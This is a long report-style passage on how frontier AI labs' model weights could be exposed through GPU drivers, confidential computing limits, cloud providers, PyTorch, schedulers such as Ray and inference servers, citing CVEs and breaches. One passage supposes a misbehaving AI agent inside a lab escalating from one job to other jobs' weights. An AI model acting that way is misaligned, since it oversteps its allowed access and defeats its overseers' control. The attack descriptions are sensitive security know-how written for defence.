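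NVIDIA's confidential computing feature, introduced with the H100, is meant to keep the host from accessing a job. The job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, so neither the hypervisor nor the cloud provider's administrators can read it. The GPU takes commands only from that virtual machine, blocks everyone else from the protected part of its memory, and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. Before sending any weights, the lab can request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware and settings in use.

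The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in GPU memory (HBM), although people often say it encrypts them there. NVIDIA relies on access controls to stop software from reading the weights. It also relies on the HBM being in the same package as the processor, which makes the connections between them hard for a thief to tap.

When eight H100s work together in confidential mode, they exchange data over NVLink without encryption. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in its next generation of GPUs, Blackwell. The H100's confidential mode also ruled out direct transfers between GPU memory and the network, which large training jobs rely on for speed. The mode has therefore been easier to use for inference than for training. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in 2025, but no lab is known to train its frontier models in confidential mode.

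Confidential computing reduces the number of parties that a lab has to trust, but NVIDIA remains one of them. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and issues the keys behind the GPU's attestation. Its driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, so the protection would not keep out a malicious driver. The lab also has to trust the maker of the main processor, usually Intel or AMD, and all the lab's own software in the virtual machine. The host can still switch everything off, because confidential computing does not protect availability.

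Physical access is another weak point. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to intercept traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, which let them produce false attestations, including ones that misled a customer about a GPU's protection. The attack can't be carried out remotely, but someone left alone in the server room for long enough might manage it.

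### Two flaws in the Container Toolkit

Wiz, a cloud-security company, found two flaws in the Container Toolkit, both of which NVIDIA scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. In each case, a program with root rights on the host relied on something that the container's creator could control, even though containers are supposed to hold untrusted code.

In September 2024, NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit to fix a flaw listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2024-0132, which affected all earlier versions. The toolkit checked a location in the container's files and used it a moment later, and an attacker could change it in between. The toolkit could then expose the host's entire file system to the container, and the attacker could use that access to take over the host. The fix could be bypassed, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025.

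CVE-2025-23266 was simpler to exploit. The toolkit ran a small helper program on the host, as root, each time a GPU container started. The helper inherited settings from the container, and an attacker could use one of them to make it load their code. Wiz demonstrated a three-line exploit. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in July 2025 with toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* (2025) explains that administrators who could not update at once could turn off the helper.

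Wiz estimated that more than 35% of cloud environments had a version of the toolkit with the 2024 flaw installed, and about 37% had one with the 2025 flaw. An attacker would also need to run a container of their choosing there, which would be easy on a service that rents out GPUs by the hour and much harder inside a company that runs only its own containers. The estimates therefore mainly show how widespread the toolkit is, not how many of those environments an outsider could have broken into.

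### 114 flaws in one day

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the display driver, which despite its name also runs data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. They affected the driver's kernel component and the firmware, among other places, and the possible results included running code, gaining extra privileges and tampering with data.

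The other 16 were in NVIDIA's vGPU software. The worst of all 114, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 and was in the vGPU manager for Linux, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). A cloud provider that splits GPUs among customers had to treat this as an emergency. A lab that gives each job whole GPUs doesn't need the vGPU manager and may not have it installed.

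A release covering 114 flaws is unusual even for NVIDIA. Its May 2026 bulletin covered only 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The site stack.watch lists 418 published flaws in NVIDIA's products so far in 2026, up from 174 in 2025 and 34 in 2024.

AI is an obvious possible explanation for NVIDIA's long list of fixes, since recent models are very good at finding software flaws. NVIDIA was among the companies that Anthropic allowed to use one of the best, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive testing, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Enlists Nvidia to Hunt Thousands of Zero-Day Bugs*. Other companies were publishing long lists of fixes too, which suggests that the cause was not specific to NVIDIA. Headlines on Security NEXT from around the same time mention 108 security fixes in a single version of Google's Chrome browser.

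NVIDIA's credits do not establish whether AI helped find the September flaws. The company credits people for several of them, including at least one member of its own security team. For an earlier flaw, it credited an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine" called Atuin, along with researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. But researchers who use an AI model need not mention it, so a list of human names is weak evidence that people worked unaided.

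The timing also doesn't fit the idea that one model caused the increase, because the number of published flaws had already risen fivefold between 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By then, more researchers were looking at NVIDIA's products because they had become so valuable. A company can also raise its count by publishing flaws that its own staff find instead of fixing them quietly. AI probably accounts for some of the 114 flaws, but there is no public evidence of how many.

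A high count may also be good news, because a flaw that NVIDIA has fixed is less useful to an attacker than one nobody has reported. This is only true if operators install the fix, and driver updates can require them to restart jobs or reboot machines, which is expensive on a busy cluster.

### The NHN Cloud breach

In late 2026, attackers used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. NHN Cloud, the large South Korean provider that runs the facility, disclosed the breach on December 6. The facility has served the government's AI programme since October 2023 and has about 200 institutional and commercial customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver*.

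NHN Cloud recorded the first intrusion attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. It reported that the attacker had exploited a driver flaw to break into a container, and that its investigation then found malware on hypervisors. Faisal writes that some customers' virtual machines on the affected hypervisors had communicated with outside servers, and that the contents of services running on them had been exposed. The company blocked two internet addresses, isolated the machines the attacker had used and reported the breach to the Korean authorities. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data. That is a narrower statement than "no data stolen", the wording in one headline on Fadilpašić's (2026) story, *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*.

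NHN Cloud has not identified the flaw or the driver version. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, finds no known link between the attack and the flaws NVIDIA disclosed on September 30. If the attacker used one of those flaws, NHN Cloud had had 60 days to install the fix, but faster updating would not have helped if the flaw was new.

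Much of the attacker's route is also unknown. Driver flaws normally help an attacker who is already running code in a container to get out, but NHN Cloud described the flaw as the way in. No one has said how the attacker got into a container, though they may have rented it or used a stolen login. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that NHN Cloud also did not explain how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. Some summaries leave out that gap. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* ("NVIDIA GPUs found to have a vulnerability"), relaying Chinese state television, says the hackers used the driver flaws to enter the hypervisor directly.

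They may have done so. But ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud also found that one of its management tools had been compromised, disabled the tool's programming interface, and revoked access rights it thought had leaked. An attacker with a provider's management credentials might not need a driver flaw to reach the provider's hypervisors. So the breach is good evidence that criminals or spies now exploit GPU drivers, but weaker evidence that a driver flaw alone can defeat a cloud provider's isolation.

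The number of affected customers, the type of malware and the attacker's identity are all unknown as well.

### Do these cases apply to a lab with its own machines?

The Container Toolkit flaws were alarming because GPU clouds let different customers run containers on the same machine. Frontier labs generally train on whole machines, and often in whole buildings, that no other customer uses, so an outsider cannot simply pay to run a container on the same machine as Claude or GPT.

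To exploit such a driver flaw inside a lab, an attacker must already be able to run code on the cluster. Employees can do this, as can intruders who have stolen an employee's login and anyone who gets malicious code into a package the lab uses. AI agents now run a lot of code inside labs too, and a misbehaving agent would be in much the same position as a malicious employee. The flaw could let any of them go from running one job to controlling the whole machine, with access to the weights of any other job on it. It is less useful to someone whose job already has access to the best model.

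OSG, a consortium that pools research computers across the US, advised its members to install NVIDIA's May fixes first on shared and multi-user GPU systems and on any that run code from outside (OSG, 2026). A lab's research cluster seems to meet both conditions, even if every user works for the lab. Machines that run only one finished model are less urgent, provided that nobody can start new programs on them.

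Dedicated machines also have to be set up and reset automatically, thousands at a time. NVIDIA sells software for this too, the NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller. In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). One was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity because the program contained built-in login credentials, and another allowed access to an important function without any login. Version 2.0 fixed them all. No lab is known to use this product, but every large cluster needs something like it, and a flaw in such software could expose all the machines without an attacker having to escape from a container. If a lab rents its machines, the cloud provider's control plane has similar control over them.

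A container escape is less likely in a lab than in a public GPU cloud, mainly because fewer people can attempt one. But it could do more damage, given what is on the machines.

### A malicious release would be a different problem

The Wiz flaws, the September bulletins and the NHN Cloud breach all involve mistakes in software that NVIDIA released in good faith. Dedicated machines and strong container isolation would not protect against a malicious driver release, because its code would run in the kernel from the start.

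The attacker's code would still have to send the weights somewhere, so limits on outgoing traffic would still help. Labs and clouds also run different driver versions and update them at different times. Testing a driver on a few machines first might reveal odd behavior.

No malicious NVIDIA driver release is publicly known. The closest case came in February 2022, when Lapsus$, an extortion group, stole about a terabyte of data from NVIDIA. It leaked source code, employees' login details and two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Within days, other criminals had used the certificates to sign malware, including password-stealing tools. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because Microsoft makes an exception for old drivers.

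The stolen certificates were a real danger to Windows computers, including any that lab staff used as office laptops, but they mattered far less to training clusters. Clusters run Linux, which does not use those certificates to check drivers, and NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware with separate keys. An attacker also needed another way to deliver the files signed with the certificates. The certificates gave no access to NVIDIA's download servers or to the systems that build its drivers, and nothing public suggests that Lapsus$ altered an official release the way Russian intelligence altered SolarWinds' updates.

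## What can someone inside a cloud provider reach?

A lab that rents its machines has to trust the company that owns them, as well as the companies that make the chips and drivers. This applies to nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic run. What a dishonest employee of the provider, or an intruder posing as one, could take depends on which of the provider's systems they control and what kind of machine the lab rents.

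### What the provider controls

Ordinary virtual machines run on the provider's hypervisor and may share a server with other customers' virtual machines. A lab can also rent whole servers, called "bare metal", and install its own operating system on them with no hypervisor underneath. Or it can build its own data centre. The table shows who usually controls each layer.

| Layer | Virtual machines | Rented bare metal | Lab's own data centre | Could control of it expose weights? |
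|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Provider | Provider | Lab | Yes, with skill and enough time beside the machine |
| Firmware and management controllers | Provider | Provider | Lab | Usually |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None | Lab, if it uses one | Yes, unless confidential computing blocks it |
| Control plane (systems that create and configure machines) | Provider | Provider | Lab | Often, by changing machines or permissions |
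| Storage | Provider | Provider or lab | Lab | Only if the files are unencrypted or the attacker has the keys |
| Logins and encryption keys | Often the provider | Provider or lab | Lab | Yes, if they open stored weights |
| Power, cooling and usage records | Provider | Provider | Lab | No, though an attacker could stop the work or learn its scale |

A training job regularly saves the model's current state to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is therefore also a portable copy of the model. An intruder who can read one can copy the model without access to the GPUs.

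Renting bare metal removes the provider's hypervisor, which is probably the easiest way to read a running machine's memory. But each server still has a management controller, a separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. An intruder who controlled it might be able to restart the server with altered software and wait for the next job to load weights. The restart would interrupt training, but servers in a large cluster fail so often that the lab might not find it suspicious. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat these management systems as their most sensitive network, because compromising one can spread across a whole cluster. IAPS adds that a thief could send weights out over the management network, so a lab that limits only its main connection could miss the theft.

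Frontier labs seem aware of the problem. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an investigation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that they rent bare metal and generally give the operators of newer GPU clouds read-only access. Read-only access stops the operator's staff from changing things through an ordinary login, but it doesn't limit what they could do through firmware or physical access to the hardware.

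A lab with its own data centre no longer has to trust a cloud provider, but it still has to trust builders, equipment makers and maintenance contractors. It also takes on all the security work the provider used to do. A company with a few thousand employees may well do that work worse than Google or Amazon.

### How providers keep their own staff out

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls its barriers the Nitro System. AWS (2024) describes three main parts. Nitro Cards control the server and handle its storage and networking, independently of the main processor. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes, and a small hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart. Bare-metal customers run without the hypervisor, but their data still passes in and out through AWS's cards.

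According to AWS, none of its staff can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. Operators can only send a limited set of commands, all of which are logged and none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, engineers sometimes can't debug a faulty server directly and have to reproduce the problem on test hardware.

AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to check these claims, and the resulting review, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), found no gaps in the design. Operators' access tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. But the reviewers relied on interviews and AWS's documents, without hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor's code, the firmware, the cards or the physical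 security of the buildings. The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system well, but weaker evidence that the running machines match the design.

In 2026 AWS added a mathematical proof that part of its hypervisor isolates virtual machines from each other. The proof is 330,000 lines long and fully checked by computer, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it covers the basic steps of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The proven component is available only on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing, but it would not protect a lab from an intruder who used a stolen administrator login.

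AWS also writes, signs and distributes the Nitro software, so a lab still has to trust AWS's release process. Redford and Kuan concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not slip in unauthorised functions, but that conclusion also rests on documents and interviews. In the SolarWinds attack, customers installed malicious code because it came in a signed release they trusted.

A lab can protect its checkpoints by encrypting them with keys it controls, so that staff who run the storage system see only encrypted data. However, the training job needs the key to load a checkpoint, and anyone who controls the machine then may be able to take both the key and the checkpoint. To reduce this risk, the lab can release the key only after the machine has produced an attestation of its software. If the provider runs the key service and checks the logins to it, someone who takes over the lab's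 administrator account may also be able to request the key.

TEE.fail, the physical attack on confidential computing described earlier, was one of several in 2025. Another, Battering RAM, used a module that cost less than 50 euros to extract data from protected cloud servers, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such products are supposed to protect against physical access.

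Schneier's objection seems right for a lab renting from a provider it doesn't fully trust, because the provider's staff have physical access to the servers. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, so physical access alone is not enough. But after one successful attack, a lab that releases its keys to any machine with a valid attestation might accept a forged one and send the keys to the attacker, unless it also checks the machine's identity.

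### What Storm-0558 did with one Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China's government read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

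When a person signs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a signed digital pass that other services accept. Storm-0558 had stolen one of the keys that Microsoft used to sign tokens, so it could make its own and get in without anyone's password. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it open business and government mailboxes too. As a result, the group could get into almost any mailbox in the world on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

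The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing its consumer keys by hand but stopped that year after the process was linked to a major outage. Microsoft also failed to detect the intrusion on its own. The State Department noticed unusual activity in a log that customers could get only by paying for a premium licence, and most of the other victims did not have that log.

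Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published one of them as the most probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the post until six months later. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key, so it could not be sure that it had fixed the weakness the group had used or that the group had taken no other keys.

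One stolen key worked for so many customers partly because of Microsoft's design choices. Other large clouds had designs that would have limited the damage. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged one. AWS and Oracle give customers separate keys and have them sign individual requests, which leaves less for a thief to reuse.

### Why reading mail is easier than copying weights

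A mail server has to show readable messages to anyone with a valid token, and it sends them to phones and laptops all day. A lab can keep its weights under separate permissions, encrypt them with its own keys and block most outgoing traffic from the machines that use them. If the 60,000 State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they would total about 6 gigabytes, and a two-terabyte model would be more than 300 times larger.

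The stolen key could have unlocked some other Microsoft and third-party applications, but Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only for email. There is no public evidence that the key would have given access to customers' machines or stored files in Azure.

An identity compromise could still lead to the theft of weights if the intruder forged a token for someone who manages a lab's cloud account. The intruder could then potentially give themselves access to the checkpoints, or create a machine that already had it. Storm-0558 may have been interested in this kind of access. When it got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, it looked for documents about how Microsoft manages Azure and its identity systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. It got in through the already compromised laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought.

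Email is also worth stealing, because lab staff may discuss training methods in it and a mailbox often contains password-reset links and details of other systems.

### One fault in Northern Virginia

Late on October 19, 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region set off a disruption that lasted over 15 hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. Their only obvious connection was that they all relied on AWS.

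AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a flaw in the software that maintains the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Three copies of one program update these records, each in a different location so that the system can survive a failure. One copy, running unusually slowly, overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. The extra copies didn't prevent the outage because the fault lay in how the copies interacted.

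AWS restored the address in under three hours, but other systems had fallen behind by then. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. A training run on working machines could probably have continued for a while if it did not need the database or replacements for failed servers.

Some customers outside Northern Virginia had problems too. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, used an identity service in Northern Virginia to look up certain users, so customers in every region could not run queries with those logins for about an hour and a half. Some people also had trouble signing in to AWS's management website for other regions. A customer with everything in Oregon could still have been affected, and would have had no easy way of knowing about the dependency beforehand.

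The outage was an accident and exposed no data, but it is good evidence that separate customers of one cloud can depend on the same small component, even in different regions. AWS later switched off the faulty address software worldwide, which suggests that other regions were running it too.

### Are newer GPU clouds less secure?

Newer GPU clouds, or neoclouds, generally look less secure than the largest providers, though the evidence is patchy. The best evidence comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They used known flaws and ordinary tools, and found that several providers had failed to isolate customers from one another.

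At one provider, customers shared control software, and much of the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that ran code in another customer's environment, using a second account of their own as the target. Elsewhere, a key behind a monitoring dashboard let them read every customer's logs, including those of banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The logs showed details such as GPU use and project names, but not model weights. On a third cluster, a badly configured InfiniBand network revealed 532 machines and connections, some belonging to other customers.

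Most of these failures would matter less to a lab that has a whole cluster to itself, but two others could affect bare metal. One provider had a single key that gave it root access to every machine in the cluster. The testers also found at least one server where a customer could reach the small computer inside the network card. That computer has its own operating system, so reinstalling the server doesn't clean it. A customer could leave altered software there for the next one, even one who rents the entire machine.

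The large clouds also appear to put more into security than the neoclouds do. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security programme, though that surely includes many people who don't specialise in security. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had fewer than 900 employees in total at the end of that year, though it has grown since. Microsoft and Google offer outside researchers six-figure rewards for reporting serious flaws. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid for such reports. They also found that only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked security bulletins automatically. The rest mostly updated their software monthly or less often.

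Large providers can also run outdated software. Microsoft's Azure passed most of the version checks that Nanos and colleagues describe, but its NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum safe version in both environments they tested. The researchers give few counts and leave most providers unnamed, so their results don't show how common each failure is. A lab spending billions of dollars would also presumably get a more carefully built cluster than a reviewer borrowing a few machines. One provider said a security key was missing because it had rushed to get the test cluster ready.

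The large clouds have a worse public security record than the neoclouds. In January 2024, less than a year after Storm-0558's intrusion, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had got into its corporate email, and later that the intruders had also reached source code and internal systems. But the large clouds have been prime targets for much longer, and governments investigate their breaches. Neoclouds have had less time to build up a record, and one with no known breaches may be secure or may have failed to notice them. Some may also discourage publication of security problems. After Nanos and colleagues reported that they could see other customers' machines at one provider, its marketing team twice asked them to remove or soften the sentence.

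A lab can't rely on a provider's security certificate, because the common security standards were not written for clusters that train AI models. Several groups are working on replacements. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included an AI data-centre framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a proposed SL3 standard from RAND and the draft SL5 standard. Until one of these is in use, each lab has to inspect its providers itself and write its security requirements into the contract.

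## How exposed are labs through PyTorch and job schedulers?

A lab can rent well-run machines and still expose its weights through the software it installs on them. The framework and the job scheduler matter most because the framework handles the weights directly and the scheduler can start programs on every machine.

### Inside the training process

A framework such as PyTorch turns researchers' Python code into calculations on thousands of accelerators. It keeps the weights in memory, computes how each batch of data should change them, and saves the checkpoints. This happens inside the training process, so malicious code in the framework could read the weights without exploiting a flaw in the driver or the operating system. On a large run, each process holds only part of the model, but the same framework runs in all of them.

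Malicious code could also change the weights. If it introduced tiny errors into the calculations, the next model might turn out slightly worse, and the lab might blame the data. Even accidental errors can be hard to trace. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of Claude's faulty answers, including the XLA bug.

Like the CUDA libraries, a framework runs with only the job's permissions, so a malicious framework would not control the whole machine. JAX has the same access to weights as PyTorch, but Google leads its development, so Google DeepMind gets its framework from its parent company.

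PyTorch also doesn't encrypt the messages that its processes exchange when a job runs on many machines, or check who sent them. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, anybody with access to the network between those machines can run code with the rights of the user who started PyTorch. The developers left these protections out for speed and don't consider their absence a vulnerability. That is reasonable on a closed network, but an intruder who gets into one machine on the training network may be able to take over the whole job.

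### Who controls PyTorch?

Meta developed PyTorch and transferred it in 2022 to the new PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. According to The Decoder, the first governing body had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised to clearly separate business and technical governance. Joining the foundation therefore doesn't give a company the right to change the code, though the company can employ people who have that right. Many of PyTorch's maintainers work for Meta.

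Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch. Maintainers of each part review the proposals, a smaller group of core maintainers oversees them, and a lead maintainer makes the final decision. PyTorch (2026) lists five active maintainers for the systems that build and test the software, which is a small team for a product that at least three frontier labs use.

Many more people can write to PyTorch's code repository, because the project readily gives regular contributors that permission. But only administrators and an automated merge program can change the main version or a release. The merge program first checks that the right maintainers have approved the change.

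The foundation that hosts PyTorch also hosts Ray, a scheduler, and vLLM, a program for running trained models, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The projects don't necessarily share build machines or passwords.

### From source code to a lab's cluster

To make a release, PyTorch's engineers copy the main code into a separate branch, which then takes mostly small fixes. Someone with the right permissions marks a version as a release candidate, which starts an automated build. The team tests the files, often going through several candidates. It then publishes the final ones on PyTorch's download server and on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install packages. PyTorch's schedule lists December 2024 for the version 2.6 branch and January 2025 for the release.

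Malicious source code would have to survive those weeks of testing to reach a stable release. An attacker who altered the finished files just before publication would avoid most of the testing and all of the code review. PyPI accounts are another target. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool for calling AI models, on PyPI and Docker.

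In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch's "nightly" test version. For five days, Linux users who installed that version with pip, the standard tool, got the attacker's package, which could upload their login keys and other files. PyTorch said stable releases were unaffected. It renamed the component and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

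A lab can avoid much of this by downloading the source code, reviewing it and building PyTorch on its own machines. It then no longer has to trust PyTorch's build machines, PyTorch's download server or the PyPI copy. It could still miss a malicious change in the source, since version 2.6 has about 1.3 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++. A lab would probably review only what had changed since the last version it accepted. It would also need to get the other packages that PyTorch uses from a source it trusts, and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries come as compiled files that the lab can't rebuild.

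### How outsiders took over PyTorch's build machines

In January 2024 two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, disclosed that they had taken over some of PyTorch's build machines the previous summer. PyTorch automatically tests changes that outsiders propose, which means running their code. It ran some of these tests on machines that it reused for other jobs without wiping them in between, so an intruder could stay on a machine and steal credentials from later jobs. PyTorch required approval to run the tests only for people who had never contributed before, and the researchers got past that by first contributing a typo fix.

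The credentials they obtained let them upload files to PyTorch's release page on GitHub and to its storage at Amazon. They could also access more than 93 of the project's code repositories. They believed they could have added code to the main version of PyTorch by using one stolen account to approve a change from another, but they didn't try. As proof of access, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release.

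The researchers did not know who downloaded the copies stored at Amazon, and they did not demonstrate that they could replace the files on PyPI, so it is unclear how many users a malicious version would have reached. Still, a state with the same access would have had several ways to try to distribute one, and it could have spent longer on the attempt than the two researchers, who wanted to report the problem quickly.

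Meta, which handled the report, paid Stawinski and Khan $5,500. Another researcher had taken over a single PyTorch build machine earlier in 2023 and received $10,000, but PyTorch had not fixed the underlying weakness. Meta told Stawinski and Khan in October 2023 that it considered the problem mitigated, and they disagreed.

The security policy published with version 2.6 describes a more thorough repair. PyTorch now builds each release on fresh machines, discards them afterwards, and doesn't reuse parts from earlier builds. It keeps the passwords for publishing releases out of the build system, so publishing requires an extra manual step. Outsiders' test runs need approval. PyTorch still reuses some test machines and assumes that an attacker could steal any secrets those machines can access. These measures address the weakness the researchers used, but the policy is PyTorch's own account,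 and the researchers had not examined the new set-up closely when they published.

Other frameworks have had similar problems. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes weaknesses in the build system of TensorFlow, Google's older framework, that could have let an attacker create malicious releases. Khan and Stawinski found these weaknesses too.

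### What a scheduler can start

Besides choosing the machines for each job, a scheduler starts the job on them. Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray do this in somewhat different ways.

| Scheduler | Typical use | How it starts code |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Running containers across a data centre | A central service tells a program on each machine which containers to start |
| Slurm | Long jobs on supercomputers and GPU clusters | A central controller sends jobs to a program on each machine, which normally runs as root |
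| Ray | Spreading Python work over many machines, sometimes within a Kubernetes or Slurm job | Worker processes on each machine run the code that Ray sends them |

An intruder who controls the scheduler can submit a malicious job, and the machines will run it like any other. Kubernetes and Slurm can check who is submitting a job and limit what that person may run, so a researcher's stolen login should be less dangerous than an administrator's. These limits don't help if the intruder controls the central service that enforces them.

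Slurm is open-source software, but NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that develops it, in December 2025. A cluster that runs Slurm on NVIDIA GPUs may now depend on one company for its chips, drivers and scheduler.

### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Ray was built for trusted networks, and by default it ran jobs from anyone who could reach its control page. Security researchers recorded this as a vulnerability in 2023. Ray's maintainers disputed that, saying users should run Ray only in a "strictly-controlled network environment". Many users put it on the open internet anyway. By March 2024 attackers had compromised thousands of servers, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Because the vulnerability was disputed, most automatic scanners didn't warn about it.

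Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet in November 2025, during a new wave of attacks. Some were decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

The attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to run their code on every machine in a cluster, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. They mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and they used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners wouldn't notice. They also hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring and searched for cloud credentials. On November 5, GitLab, a code-hosting service, removed the account they used to distribute their software, but by November 10 they had moved to GitHub.

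Lumelsky and Elbaz don't name any frontier lab among the victims, and a frontier lab is unlikely to put a training cluster on the open internet. But OpenAI's president said in 2022 that the company was using Ray to train its largest models. If a lab relies on a closed network to protect Ray, an intruder who gets inside that network can do what the cryptocurrency miners did. Ray has since added an optional login check.

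Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in the Tencent report *Securing the AI Agent* that people frequently expose tools such as Ray and vLLM directly to untrusted networks. Many of these users are individuals or small teams with limited security expertise, so the finding is weak evidence of how exposed the frontier labs are.

### The same mistake in several inference servers

An inference server is a program that loads a finished model and answers requests. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that the inference server in Meta's Llama Stack accepted messages from the network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. Assessors disagreed about the flaw's severity, scoring it 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

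Oligo Security later found nearly the same mistake in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max. In *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, it traced the problem to code that developers had copied between projects, sometimes line for line. The affected SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. The evidence of copying is weaker for TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have made the same mistake independently.

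Each project had to fix its own version. Meta did so in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025, and Modular in June. When Oligo Security published its findings, SGLang's fix was still incomplete, and Microsoft's research server, Sarathi-Serve, had none. A lab that ran vLLM for one model and SGLang for another would have had the same weakness in two seemingly independent products, and updating vLLM would not have fixed SGLang.

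SGLang lists xAI among its users, but that doesn't establish that xAI ran the vulnerable part or that an outsider could have reached it. An attacker who reached a vulnerable server could run code on a machine that holds a finished model's weights, again without needing a flaw in the driver or operating system.

### What labs have built for themselves

Many large companies keep their own modified copies of open-source software, called private forks. Meta develops and tests PyTorch partly in its own private code repository. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains on a standard PyTorch release or a modified one, though a lab with thousands of GPUs has good reason to modify the parts that affect speed.

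A private fork gives a lab time to notice a malicious release, because someone has to merge the new code before it reaches the cluster. This helps only if that person reviews the changes or waits long enough for others to find the problem. A fork also makes security fixes slower to install, and the lab's own changes may add flaws that no outsider will report.

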